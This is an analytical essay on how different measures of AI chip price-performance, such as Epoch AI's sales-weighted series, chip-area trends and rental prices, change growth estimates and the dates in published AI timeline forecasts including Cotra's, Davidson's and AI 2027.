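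A chart covering a very long period is also a poor guide to recent changes. AI Impacts points out that data wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful for estimating a long-run trend, but not for judging whether the last five years have followed that trend. If performance per dollar grows 40% a year and the first value is ten times too high, comparing the first and last values gives growth of 37% a year over a century, but a decline of 12% a year over five years.

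### Weighting chips by spending

In all these studies, an obscure GPU could count as much as one that sold in the millions. Epoch AI's 2026 study weights chips by sales instead. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon, and calculates for each quarter

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

This is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending on each chip. Performance per dollar is scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The quarterly figures below are sums of entries in Epoch AI's published table. "Blackwell" means Nvidia's GB200 and GB300.

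| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Performance per dollar | Without the H20 | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q2 | 7.7 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 11.9 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 22.4 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 32.4 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0% |
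| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 42.0 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 2.27 | 2.28 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 79% |

A log-linear fit to the third column gives Epoch AI's 49% a year. The first and last quarters alone give less. They are 2.75 years apart, and performance per dollar rose 2.53-fold between them:

2.53^(1 / 2.75) = 1.40

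The fitted rate is higher than this 40% mainly because the first quarter was unusually good value, 29% above the fitted line. Comparing endpoints measures all growth from that quarter, while the fit also uses the ten quarters in between.

Weighting matters most when a new chip first goes on sale. In the first quarter of 2024, Amazon's Trainium2 entered the data with 4.19 times the performance per dollar of the reference H100, assuming Amazon pays only its procurement cost. Trainium2 accounted for 0.3% of spending, so the weighted average rose only from 0.89 to 0.94 that quarter, while an equal-weighted average of the groups in Epoch AI's table would have risen from 0.97 to 1.68.

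### Better chips or a different mix

An average like this can change because individual chips become better value or because buyers shift their money between chips. The second is called a composition effect.

Suppose buyers had kept dividing their money as they did in early 2023. The average would have risen from 0.92 to 1.06 by the end of 2025, a gain of 15%, or about 5% a year. About half of that is general inflation, and the rest is the falling price of the H100. The total gain therefore splits into

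2.53 = 1.15 × 2.20

with the change of mix as the second factor. On a logarithmic scale, the mix accounts for about 85% of the growth.

The share is this large partly because Epoch AI uses one fixed price for every chip except the H100 and H200. It is also consistent with real progress, since most of the change in mix was a move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which do more work per dollar by design.

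But changes in the mix of chips can also work against the trend. Between the first and third quarters of 2023, the average fell 6%, although no chip became worse value. Buyers were rushing to get H100s, which rose from 48% to 70% of spending and were worse value on paper than the mostly non-Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's "Other" group.

Nvidia's H20, a chip made for export to China, also pulled the average down because it delivers only about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China were around 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of all spending in the table from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, after which its share fell to nearly zero.

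Leaving out the H20 raises the fitted growth rate only slightly, from 49% to 51%, and doesn't change the endpoints, because buyers bought none in either quarter. It has a larger effect on the bend, which becomes about a fifth smaller on a logarithmic scale. If the fitted line can change slope in the second quarter of 2024, growth goes from 6% to 94% a year with the H20 and from 15% to 86% without it. The H20 belongs in a series that measures what buyers worldwide got for their money, but not in one that measures what an American laboratory could buy.

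The low prices that Google and Amazon pay for their own chips raise the average but don't make it grow faster. A series with only the A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 also grows 51% a year.

### Start dates, new sales and installed chips

Multiplying spending by performance per dollar gives the amount of computing power sold, so the same table can show how the starting date affects three trends at once. These are yearly growth factors from log-linear fits:

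| Quarters included | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 2.42 | 1.49 | 3.61 |
| 2024–2025 | 1.69 | 1.83 | 3.09 |
| 2025 only | 1.65 | 1.66 | 2.73 |

Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 makes price-performance seem to grow faster and computing power seem to grow more slowly, because spending boomed in 2023 but price-performance barely improved.

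Epoch AI's own analysis of new capacity found that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The second figure is lower than those in the table because it extends into 2026 and counts 8-bit operations instead of TPP. Over three years, the 2023 rate would multiply the computing power added per quarter by 216, and the later rate would multiply it by 16.

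The choice of period also affects simple forecasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* combined 70% growth in spending with a historical gain in cost-effectiveness of about 30% a year to get 2.2-fold growth in computing power. The article allows for a range of twofold to threefold. A 49% gain in cost-effectiveness would instead give 2.5-fold growth.

The installed stock of chips is everything sold so far minus what owners have retired, so its growth responds slowly to changes in sales growth. If yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5, sales growth drops from sixfold in the second year to 2.5-fold in the third and fourth. If nobody retires anything, the stock goes from 1 to 7 to 22 to 59.5, so it still grows 3.1-fold in the third year and 2.7-fold in the fourth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while new capacity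 grew 2.7-fold.

Price-performance has the same lag. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The average for all chips bought since the start of 2023 rose only 55% during 2025, to 1.61, compared with 2.32 for the latest purchases. Forecasts of what new spending will buy should use the figures for new purchases, while forecasts of the total computing power available should use the stock of chips and allow for installation time. By the end of 2025, makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

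### Testing the Blackwell bend

The jump in late 2024 and 2025 looks like an acceleration. A standard way to test it is to fit a line that can bend at a chosen date:

ln(performance per dollar) = a + b × time + c × (time since the date, or 0 before it)

If c is zero, there is no bend. An F-test compares the reduction in unexplained variation with the variation that remains. For a bend in the second quarter of 2024, the F value is 64, above the 5.1 threshold for significance at the 5% level with twelve points.

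That threshold assumes that the analyst chose the date before looking at the data. Someone who tries many dates and keeps the best will often find a "significant" bend in random noise. With eight independent tries, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. For large samples, statisticians correct for this by roughly doubling the threshold, to about 9. Analysts can instead take the date from outside the series. Blackwell sales began in the fourth quarter of 2024, and a bend just before that has an F value of 44, which exceeds both the original threshold and the doubled one.

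Passing this test shows that a single straight line is wrong, but not that growth has permanently sped up. A one-time step also breaks a straight line. To compare the two explanations, replace the bend with Blackwell's share of spending:

ln(performance per dollar) = a + b × time + d × (Blackwell share)

| Model | Growth per year | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 49% | 14% |
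| Bend in 2024 Q2 | 6%, then 94% | 1.8% |
| Steady growth plus Blackwell share | 11%, plus a one-time 2.6-fold gain | 0.8% |

The step fits better than the bend and doesn't require searching for a date. It fits better mainly because growth slowed at the end of the series. Performance per dollar rose by more than 20% a quarter from late 2024 to mid-2025, then by 16%, and then by only 2.5% in the last quarter, when Blackwell already had most of the market.

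The fixed basket supports the same conclusion. Its growth was about 5% a year before the third quarter of 2024 and, for a basket based on that quarter's spending, about 6.5% a year afterward. Because there is almost no bend, this shows that the bend elsewhere came from the arrival of one product generation and not from faster price cuts on existing chips. It doesn't show that technology stood still, since a fixed basket leaves out new chips by design.

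Number formats probably contributed too. Epoch AI's comparison shows a roughly 200-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300, which is possible only if the GB300 is measured at 4 bits. Reducing the GB300's figure by about a third, to match 8-bit arithmetic, lowers the three-year growth rate from 49% to about 40%. The average is then about 1.9 in both of the last two quarters.

The two models soon give different forecasts. If the bend continues, the average reaches about 4.5 by the end of 2026. If Blackwell was a step, the average stays at or below about 3.1 until the next generation arrives, even if Blackwell takes over the whole market. Sales data for 2026 aren't yet enough to tell which model is right. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some signs that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may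 reflect a lull between generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July, according to Epoch AI.

Twelve quarters also contain only one such transition in full, so the usual tests overstate how much evidence there is. Steps vary widely in size. In early 2023, the H100 gave only 1.27 times the performance per dollar of the A100. A longer comparison averages over several generations. The 37-fold gain from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300 of 2025 is 49% a year, though it includes the one-time gain from tensor cores and the move to 4-bit arithmetic. For a forecast of more than a couple of years, such an average is a safer starting point than either the 94% or the 11%.

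## What the choice does to published AI forecasts

Forecasters had to choose a hardware growth rate before most of these measurements existed. Cotra's 2020 report assumed that performance per dollar would grow 32% a year, and the AI 2027 compute forecast assumed that performance per unit of chip area would grow 35% a year, so the two similar figures measure different things. How much either rate matters depends mainly on whether AI companies keep raising their budgets.

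### Cotra's 2.5-year doubling

In Cotra's framework, which Epoch AI explains in a visual guide, the hardware trend determines how quickly the compute that a given budget buys approaches the amount an advanced AI needs. Cotra assumed that "effective FLOP/s per dollar" would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra chose this rate by judgment rather than by fitting a trend, placing it between Moore's law (a doubling every one to two years, or 41–100% growth a year) and the record from 2008 to 2018 (every three to four years, or 19–26% a year).

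The resulting 32% a year has proved fairly accurate. It is close to the 33% that Epoch AI later measured for 470 GPUs, though below the 41% for Nvidia's data center GPUs and the 49% for AI chips sold since 2023. From 2020 to 2040, annual growth of 49% would give 11 times as much computing per dollar as annual growth of 32%.

Even so, the hardware rate explains little of why Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data give 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve 30% a year, and the measured figure was 200%. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate, crossing it would take this long:

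| Assumptions | Effective compute per year | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Hardware growth raised from 32% to 49% | 4.1-fold | 19.7 |
| Algorithmic progress raised from 30% to 200% | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI's figures throughout | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

A better hardware rate would have moved the date by two years, and a better software rate by more than eight.

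The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten replied that advanced AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption didn't matter much. Both can be right. One of Cotra's anchors, based on all the computation in the history of animal evolution, requires about 10^45 operations, or 22 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. Larger budgets can supply only a few of those orders of magnitude, so a date based on that anchor depends heavily on hardware getting cheaper for decades.

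### Davidson's feedback from AI to hardware

Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate 100%. It also uses operations per dollar, but hardware progress is partly an output of its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson divided hardware and software research into many tasks and let AI take over a growing share of them. More automation leads to more research, which makes computing cheaper and so allows larger training runs.

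If a modeler estimates the productivity of hardware research from operations per dollar, a cut in Nvidia's margin counts as research progress, and the model then predicts similar gains each time AI adds more research effort. Operations per transistor or per unit of chip area would better isolate what researchers achieve, and the model could account for prices with a separate assumption.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives Davidson's original date for advanced AI as 2040, while Astral Codex Ten gives 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. The new data on compute and algorithms alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a higher estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate.

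### AI 2027 and chip area

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied its hardware figures. Instead of starting from budgets, Dean started from what factories can make:

growth in compute = growth in performance per unit of chip area × growth in chip area produced

Dean put the first factor at 1.35 a year and the second, which is limited by the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, at 1.65. Their product is about 2.2, though Dean gives it as 2.25. The leading company's share of the world's compute grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute grows 3.4-fold. That growth determines the size of the training runs in the scenario and how many experiments the company's AI researchers can run.

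Dean took the growth factor of 1.35 a year from an Epoch AI trend. It matches the rate in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, in which speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 accelerators. But that trend is per chip, and chips can get faster by getting bigger. Dean avoided this problem by checking the rate against Nvidia's product plans. Dean expected speed to increase sixfold over the three years from the H100 to the coming Rubin GPU, with a factor of 2.4 coming from extra silicon. That leaves a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area, or 36% a year.

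The same forecast contains several other hardware rates:

| Performance divided by | Change in Dean's projection | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 6-fold in three years | 82% |
| Chip area | 2.5-fold in three years | 36% |
| Dollars of total cost | $50,000 to $15,000 per H100-equivalent, 2023–2027 | 35% |
| Watts of data center power | 1,300 to 550 watts per H100-equivalent, 2023–2027 | 24% |

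Total compute growth can be calculated by multiplying growth per GPU by growth in the number of GPUs, or growth per unit of chip area by growth in total chip area. Multiplying the 82% growth per GPU by the 65% growth in chip area would count the larger dies twice. The world's compute would then appear to grow threefold a year, or 27-fold in three years instead of 11-fold.

Most of the growth behind the 36% figure had not yet happened when Dean wrote. Performance per unit of area rose 1.25-fold from the H100 to Blackwell, or about 12% a year over two years, so Rubin had to double it for the forecast to hold.

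Dean's forecast of total compute has been close so far, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. But Dean's figure for the end of 2024 was 8.5 million, while Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies about 6.7 million. Dean therefore overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If new sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires any chips, the total will reach 100 million in late summer 2027, about four months earlier than Dean projected.

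Dean's dollar figures have also been close. Dean forecast that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Operations per dollar matter only to this part of the forecast. Dean has them growing 1.4-fold a year in one place and 1.5-fold in another. The published growth in spending, 2.4-fold a year, matches the 1.4 rate (3.4 / 1.4 = 2.4) but not the 1.5 rate (3.4 / 1.5 = 2.3). Neither rate changes the amount of compute in the scenario, as long as someone is willing to pay for it.

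The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since replaced its timelines model. The new model extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete as a function of effective compute. With median settings, it predicts a superhuman AI coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model. Slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers accounts for about one year of the difference. The largest part, about two years, comes from assuming a smaller research speedup from AI.

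The group's more recent figures are in units of power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* quotes the group's 2025 estimate that global AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, and another version of that *Compute Forecast* gives the latest estimate as 300 gigawatts. To convert these figures to operations, a reader has to assume a trend in operations per watt. Starting from Dean's 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, 435 gigawatts would power 1.5 billion H100-equivalents in 2030 if efficiency grew 24% a year, and 300 gigawatts would power the same number if it grew 40% a year. The choice of efficiency trend can therefore offset a cut of almost a third in the power forecast.

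In 2026, Epoch AI converted power growth of 2.5- to 3-fold at OpenAI and Anthropic into compute growth of about fourfold. That implies a gain in compute per watt of 33% to 60%, a range wide enough to include most published trends.

### While budgets grow, and after they stop

At Epoch AI's rates of fivefold yearly growth in training compute and 3.5-fold in its cost, spending supplies

ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 78%

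of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a milestone needs a thousand times today's training compute. If budgets grow by a factor s each year for k years and then stop, and hardware improves by a fraction g per year throughout, the wait in years is

(ln 1,000 − k × ln s) / ln(1 + g)

provided that budgets stop growing before the milestone arrives. The table compares a three-year boom with two simpler cases.

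| Growth in operations per dollar | Budgets keep growing 3.5-fold a year | Budgets grow for three years, then stop | Budgets stop now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 4.6 years | 12.0 years | 26 years |
| 41% a year | 4.3 years | 9.2 years | 20 years |
| 49% a year | 4.2 years | 7.9 years | 17 years |

The choice among these hardware rates moves the milestone by about five months if spending keeps growing at its recent pace, and by nine years if budgets stay flat. If electricity is the limit instead of money, a thousandfold increase takes about 16 years at the MIT group's rate of 55% a year in performance per watt, or a little over 20 years at Epoch AI's 40%.

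Budgets had not leveled off by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that investment and compute can keep growing exponentially until 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* also predicts that the boom will last a few more years, but estimates that a frontier training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Companies probably couldn't pay the 2030 price unless AI had become far more useful by then.

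*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that if funding stops growing, training compute will grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold, matching the growth in operations per dollar. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but another gain of that size would take until about 2050. It would take until about 2057 if operations per dollar grew 30% a year, and until about 2047 if they grew 49%.

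A commenter on the article objected that profit margins can distort operations per dollar, and proposed using chip area instead, as AI 2027 does. The commenter estimated that, over the long run, performance per unit of area grows 1.2-fold a year and chip production 1.3-fold, so compute grows 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years instead of 22.

The two methods should agree, since they describe the same chips. If budgets are flat and buyers still get 1.3 times as much chip area each year, the price per unit of area must fall 23% a year, making it almost 90 times cheaper over 17 years. Lower profit margins can't do that alone. According to the article's reply, avoidable margins are at most 60% of a training system's cost, so removing them would save less than three years. The cost of producing each unit of area is also not expected to fall, according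 to the reply, because manufacturing keeps getting more complicated. Given the evidence that cost per transistor has been roughly flat, the per-dollar rate is more believable if budgets are flat. The area method is better for the next few years, when factories limit supply and buyers are willing to pay more.

Slower compute growth could also slow the software side of a forecast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes algorithmic progress with an equation from the economics of research:

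dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute available for experiments, β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. For A to grow at a steady rate, A^(−β) × E^λ must stay constant, so

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

with both growth rates on a logarithmic scale. If experiment compute has grown fivefold a year and algorithms have improved threefold, λ / β is about 0.68. Suppose budgets then stop growing. With hardware at 49% a year, algorithms eventually improve only 31% a year, and effective compute takes 10 years to grow a thousandfold. With hardware at 30%, algorithms improve 20% a year and the wait is almost 16 years.

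This model assumes that compute limits research, so adding researchers, human or AI, wouldn't speed it up. If AI can speed up software research without more chips, software progress depends much less on hardware.

### The leak into software progress

Analysts rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They often estimate it by dividing how much cheaper a result has become by the improvement in hardware. If they overestimate the hardware improvement, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa.

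Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run AI models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. They then fitted

ln(cost) = a + b × (log-odds of the score) + c × time

so that c gives the change in cost at a fixed score. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the cost of a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For open-weight models, which many companies can host and which should therefore carry smaller markups, it fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test GPQA Diamond. After dividing out hardware, Gundlach and colleagues were left with algorithmic progress of 3.2-fold a year.

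The division contains a small slip. Gundlach and colleagues write that hardware costs fell 30% a year, and they divide by 1 / 0.70 = 1.43. Their source is an Epoch AI trend in which leading chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, which means dividing by 1.30. The corrected result is 3.5-fold. Other hardware rates give the following:

| Hardware adjustment | Yearly change in operations per dollar | Algorithmic progress that remains |
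|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.43-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Epoch AI's older trend, corrected | 1.30-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Nvidia data center GPUs | 1.41-fold | 3.3-fold |
| AI chips sold since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 3.1-fold |
| H100 rental index, late 2023 to October 2025 | 1.53-fold | 3.0-fold |
| H100 and B200 rents, year to November 2026 | 0.64-fold | 7.2-fold |

The first five rows hardly differ, and the slip happened to move the published figure closer to what the later hardware data imply. The 30% trend was also an imperfect match because Epoch AI built it from the price of a complete server divided by eight and adjusted it for inflation, whereas AI model prices were in current dollars.

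Sampling error is a much larger problem. The published estimate of 3.2 has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. If the sample includes every open-weight model instead of only the competitive ones, the estimate for the same test is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse.

The last row of the table is hypothetical, because the cost data end in 2025. It combines a continued 4.6-fold fall in model prices with a 57% rise in rents. An analyst who divided by rental prices would conclude that algorithmic progress had more than doubled. If progress had instead stayed at 3.5-fold, and hosts had passed the higher rents on to their customers, model prices would have fallen only 2.3-fold. An analyst who ignored the rents would then mistake the smaller price drop for a slowdown in software progress.

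Gains from changes in number format can be miscounted as algorithmic progress in the same way. If every host had moved from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic over the 19 months of the study and doubled its speed, that alone would have cut costs 1.55-fold a year. Algorithmic progress would then be 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

Later forecasts use these estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.22 half the weight in its estimate of software progress and spreads the other half over three other measures. It describes the hardware part as about 1.3-fold, although the 3.22 comes from dividing by 1.43. Correcting this would raise the average growth in its pooled estimate by about 5% a year, which compounds to a 1.6-fold difference after ten years.

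A forecaster can avoid most of the error by using the same hardware rate throughout. If total cost falls by a factor of P and hardware improves by a factor of h, the software improvement is P / h, and multiplying the two improvements gives P whatever the value of h. Using two different hardware rates gives the wrong total. For example, multiplying the 7.2-fold annual software improvement from the rental calculation by a long-run hardware trend of 1.49 gives a 10.7-fold annual fall in total cost, more than twice the 4.6-fold fall in the data.

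### Byrnes on what algorithmic progress includes

Steven Byrnes doubts that many of these estimates measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* starts with three similar figures. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed that progress is about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found threefold. The first two figures are for training, and the third is for running a finished model. Byrnes accepts the third but attributes it mostly to distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a small one, so that improvements in large models carry over to small ones.

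For training, Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because they are harder to connect, the share of peak speed it achieves falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who multiplies the number of chips by 60% of their peak speed has already counted it as compute. Double counting also happens when a new chip supports a narrower number format and engineers find a way to train with it. The gain is counted once in the chip's listed speed and again as better software.

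Byrnes also argues that the eight-month figure partly reflects growing scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over older designs in bigger models. If developers switched to it once and then only added compute, measured algorithmic efficiency would keep rising even though nobody had improved the algorithms. In that case, faster hardware growth would show up in the data as faster "algorithmic" progress.

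As a check, Byrnes looks at the cost of matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000. A 2026 program called nanochat reaches the same level for $73, a gain of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes 6-fold to hardware, 5-fold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to engineering for particular machines and 8-fold to better data. The hardware part assumes growth of 30% a year. Other rates leave less for everything else:

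| Hardware growth per year | Hardware's part over seven years | What remains | Remaining growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.3-fold | 96-fold | 92% |
| 41% | 11-fold | 54-fold | 77% |
| 49% | 16-fold | 37-fold | 67% |

The 600-fold total also depends on GPU rental prices. The nanochat run takes 24 H100-hours, at about $3.04 each. The same program on the same chip would have cost $41 at the one-year contract rate of October 2025, a gain of more than 1,000-fold, and $79 at the index price of September 2026, a gain of 545-fold.

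Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, wrote the analysis quickly and presents the breakdown as a plausible guess. The argument about double counting is the strongest part, because it follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on the size of each factor. Double counting also affects the revised versions of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, which multiply growth in compute by threefold algorithmic progress. If part of that progress is better use of new chips, those forecasts count that part twice and give dates that are too early.

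### From faster hardware to earlier AI

A hardware metric that shows faster growth implies that advanced AI will arrive sooner only if five premises are true, and each could be false even if the others are true.

The metric has to measure work that AI developers can use. They can use much of the gain from 4-bit arithmetic, but a trend in peak speed overstates progress on work limited by memory.

A forecast from a fitted line also depends on growth continuing at the same rate, which it may not do if the data include one-time gains such as the switch to tensor cores. The usual defense is that hardware progress has always consisted of such gains, and a reply to the commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* makes this point about Moore's law. That is a fair reason not to subtract every one-time gain from a long-run average, but it doesn't justify extrapolating from a two-year burst.

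The denominator also has to be the resource developers are short of. Cheaper operations do little for a company that can't get enough chips, and they barely change the forecast date while budgets grow 3.5-fold a year.

For these forecasts to hold, extra compute must also make AI more capable. The close relation between training compute and test scores is good evidence that it does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also relies on this. Its eight-parameter model assumes current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, and gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research. But the faster progress since the first reasoning models suggests that compute is not the only cause of capability gains. *Slowdown After 2028* adds that developers may run out of natural text to train on around the end of the decade, after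 which the same increase in compute could bring a smaller gain.

Changing a forecast's hardware rate often means its other inputs should change too. If an analyst derived software progress by dividing total progress by hardware progress, a higher hardware rate means a lower software rate, and the forecast date stays the same. Spending can also offset the change, since a company that plans to train a model of a certain size may simply pay less for it when computing gets cheaper. Or spending can amplify the change, because cheaper computing can make new uses profitable and attract more investment.

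A revised hardware rate most clearly makes the forecast date earlier when the revision reflects lasting gains in usable performance, budgets have nearly stopped growing, and the forecaster measured software progress separately.

### Whether wide uncertainty covers the difference

Forecasters can reasonably reply that their ranges are already far wider than any of these differences. The blog Cold Takes defends Cotra's method as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland gives 2032 as the median date for the full automation of coding, with a 10% chance that it happens by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it takes until 2085 or later. Lifland changed that last date from the model's 2062, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. That 23-year adjustment is larger than the nine-year effect of the hardware rate with flat budgets.

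The defense works well for the next few years, when choosing a hardware rate between 30% and 49% moves a milestone by months. It works less well for the late end of the range, because in most scenarios where advanced AI takes decades, budgets stop growing, and the hardware rate then matters most. If a milestone needs a million times today's compute and budgets stop growing after three years, the wait is 38 years at 30% and 25 years at 49%.

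A forecast can also have a wide range that leaves out important sources of uncertainty. Cotra's range covered many orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how much compute an advanced AI would need, yet Astral Codex Ten notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had criticized the model for using single values instead of distributions for core variables such as the halving time of compute prices. The range therefore reflected Cotra's uncertainty about brains but not about prices and algorithms. Several smaller errors also shifted the forecast in the same direction as the large one, so they added up.

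A forecast can easily give the hardware rate its own distribution, which shows when uncertainty in that rate matters. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66% a year. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 14 to 22 years on a flat budget, but 3.9 to 4.4 years if the budget grew 3.5-fold a year.
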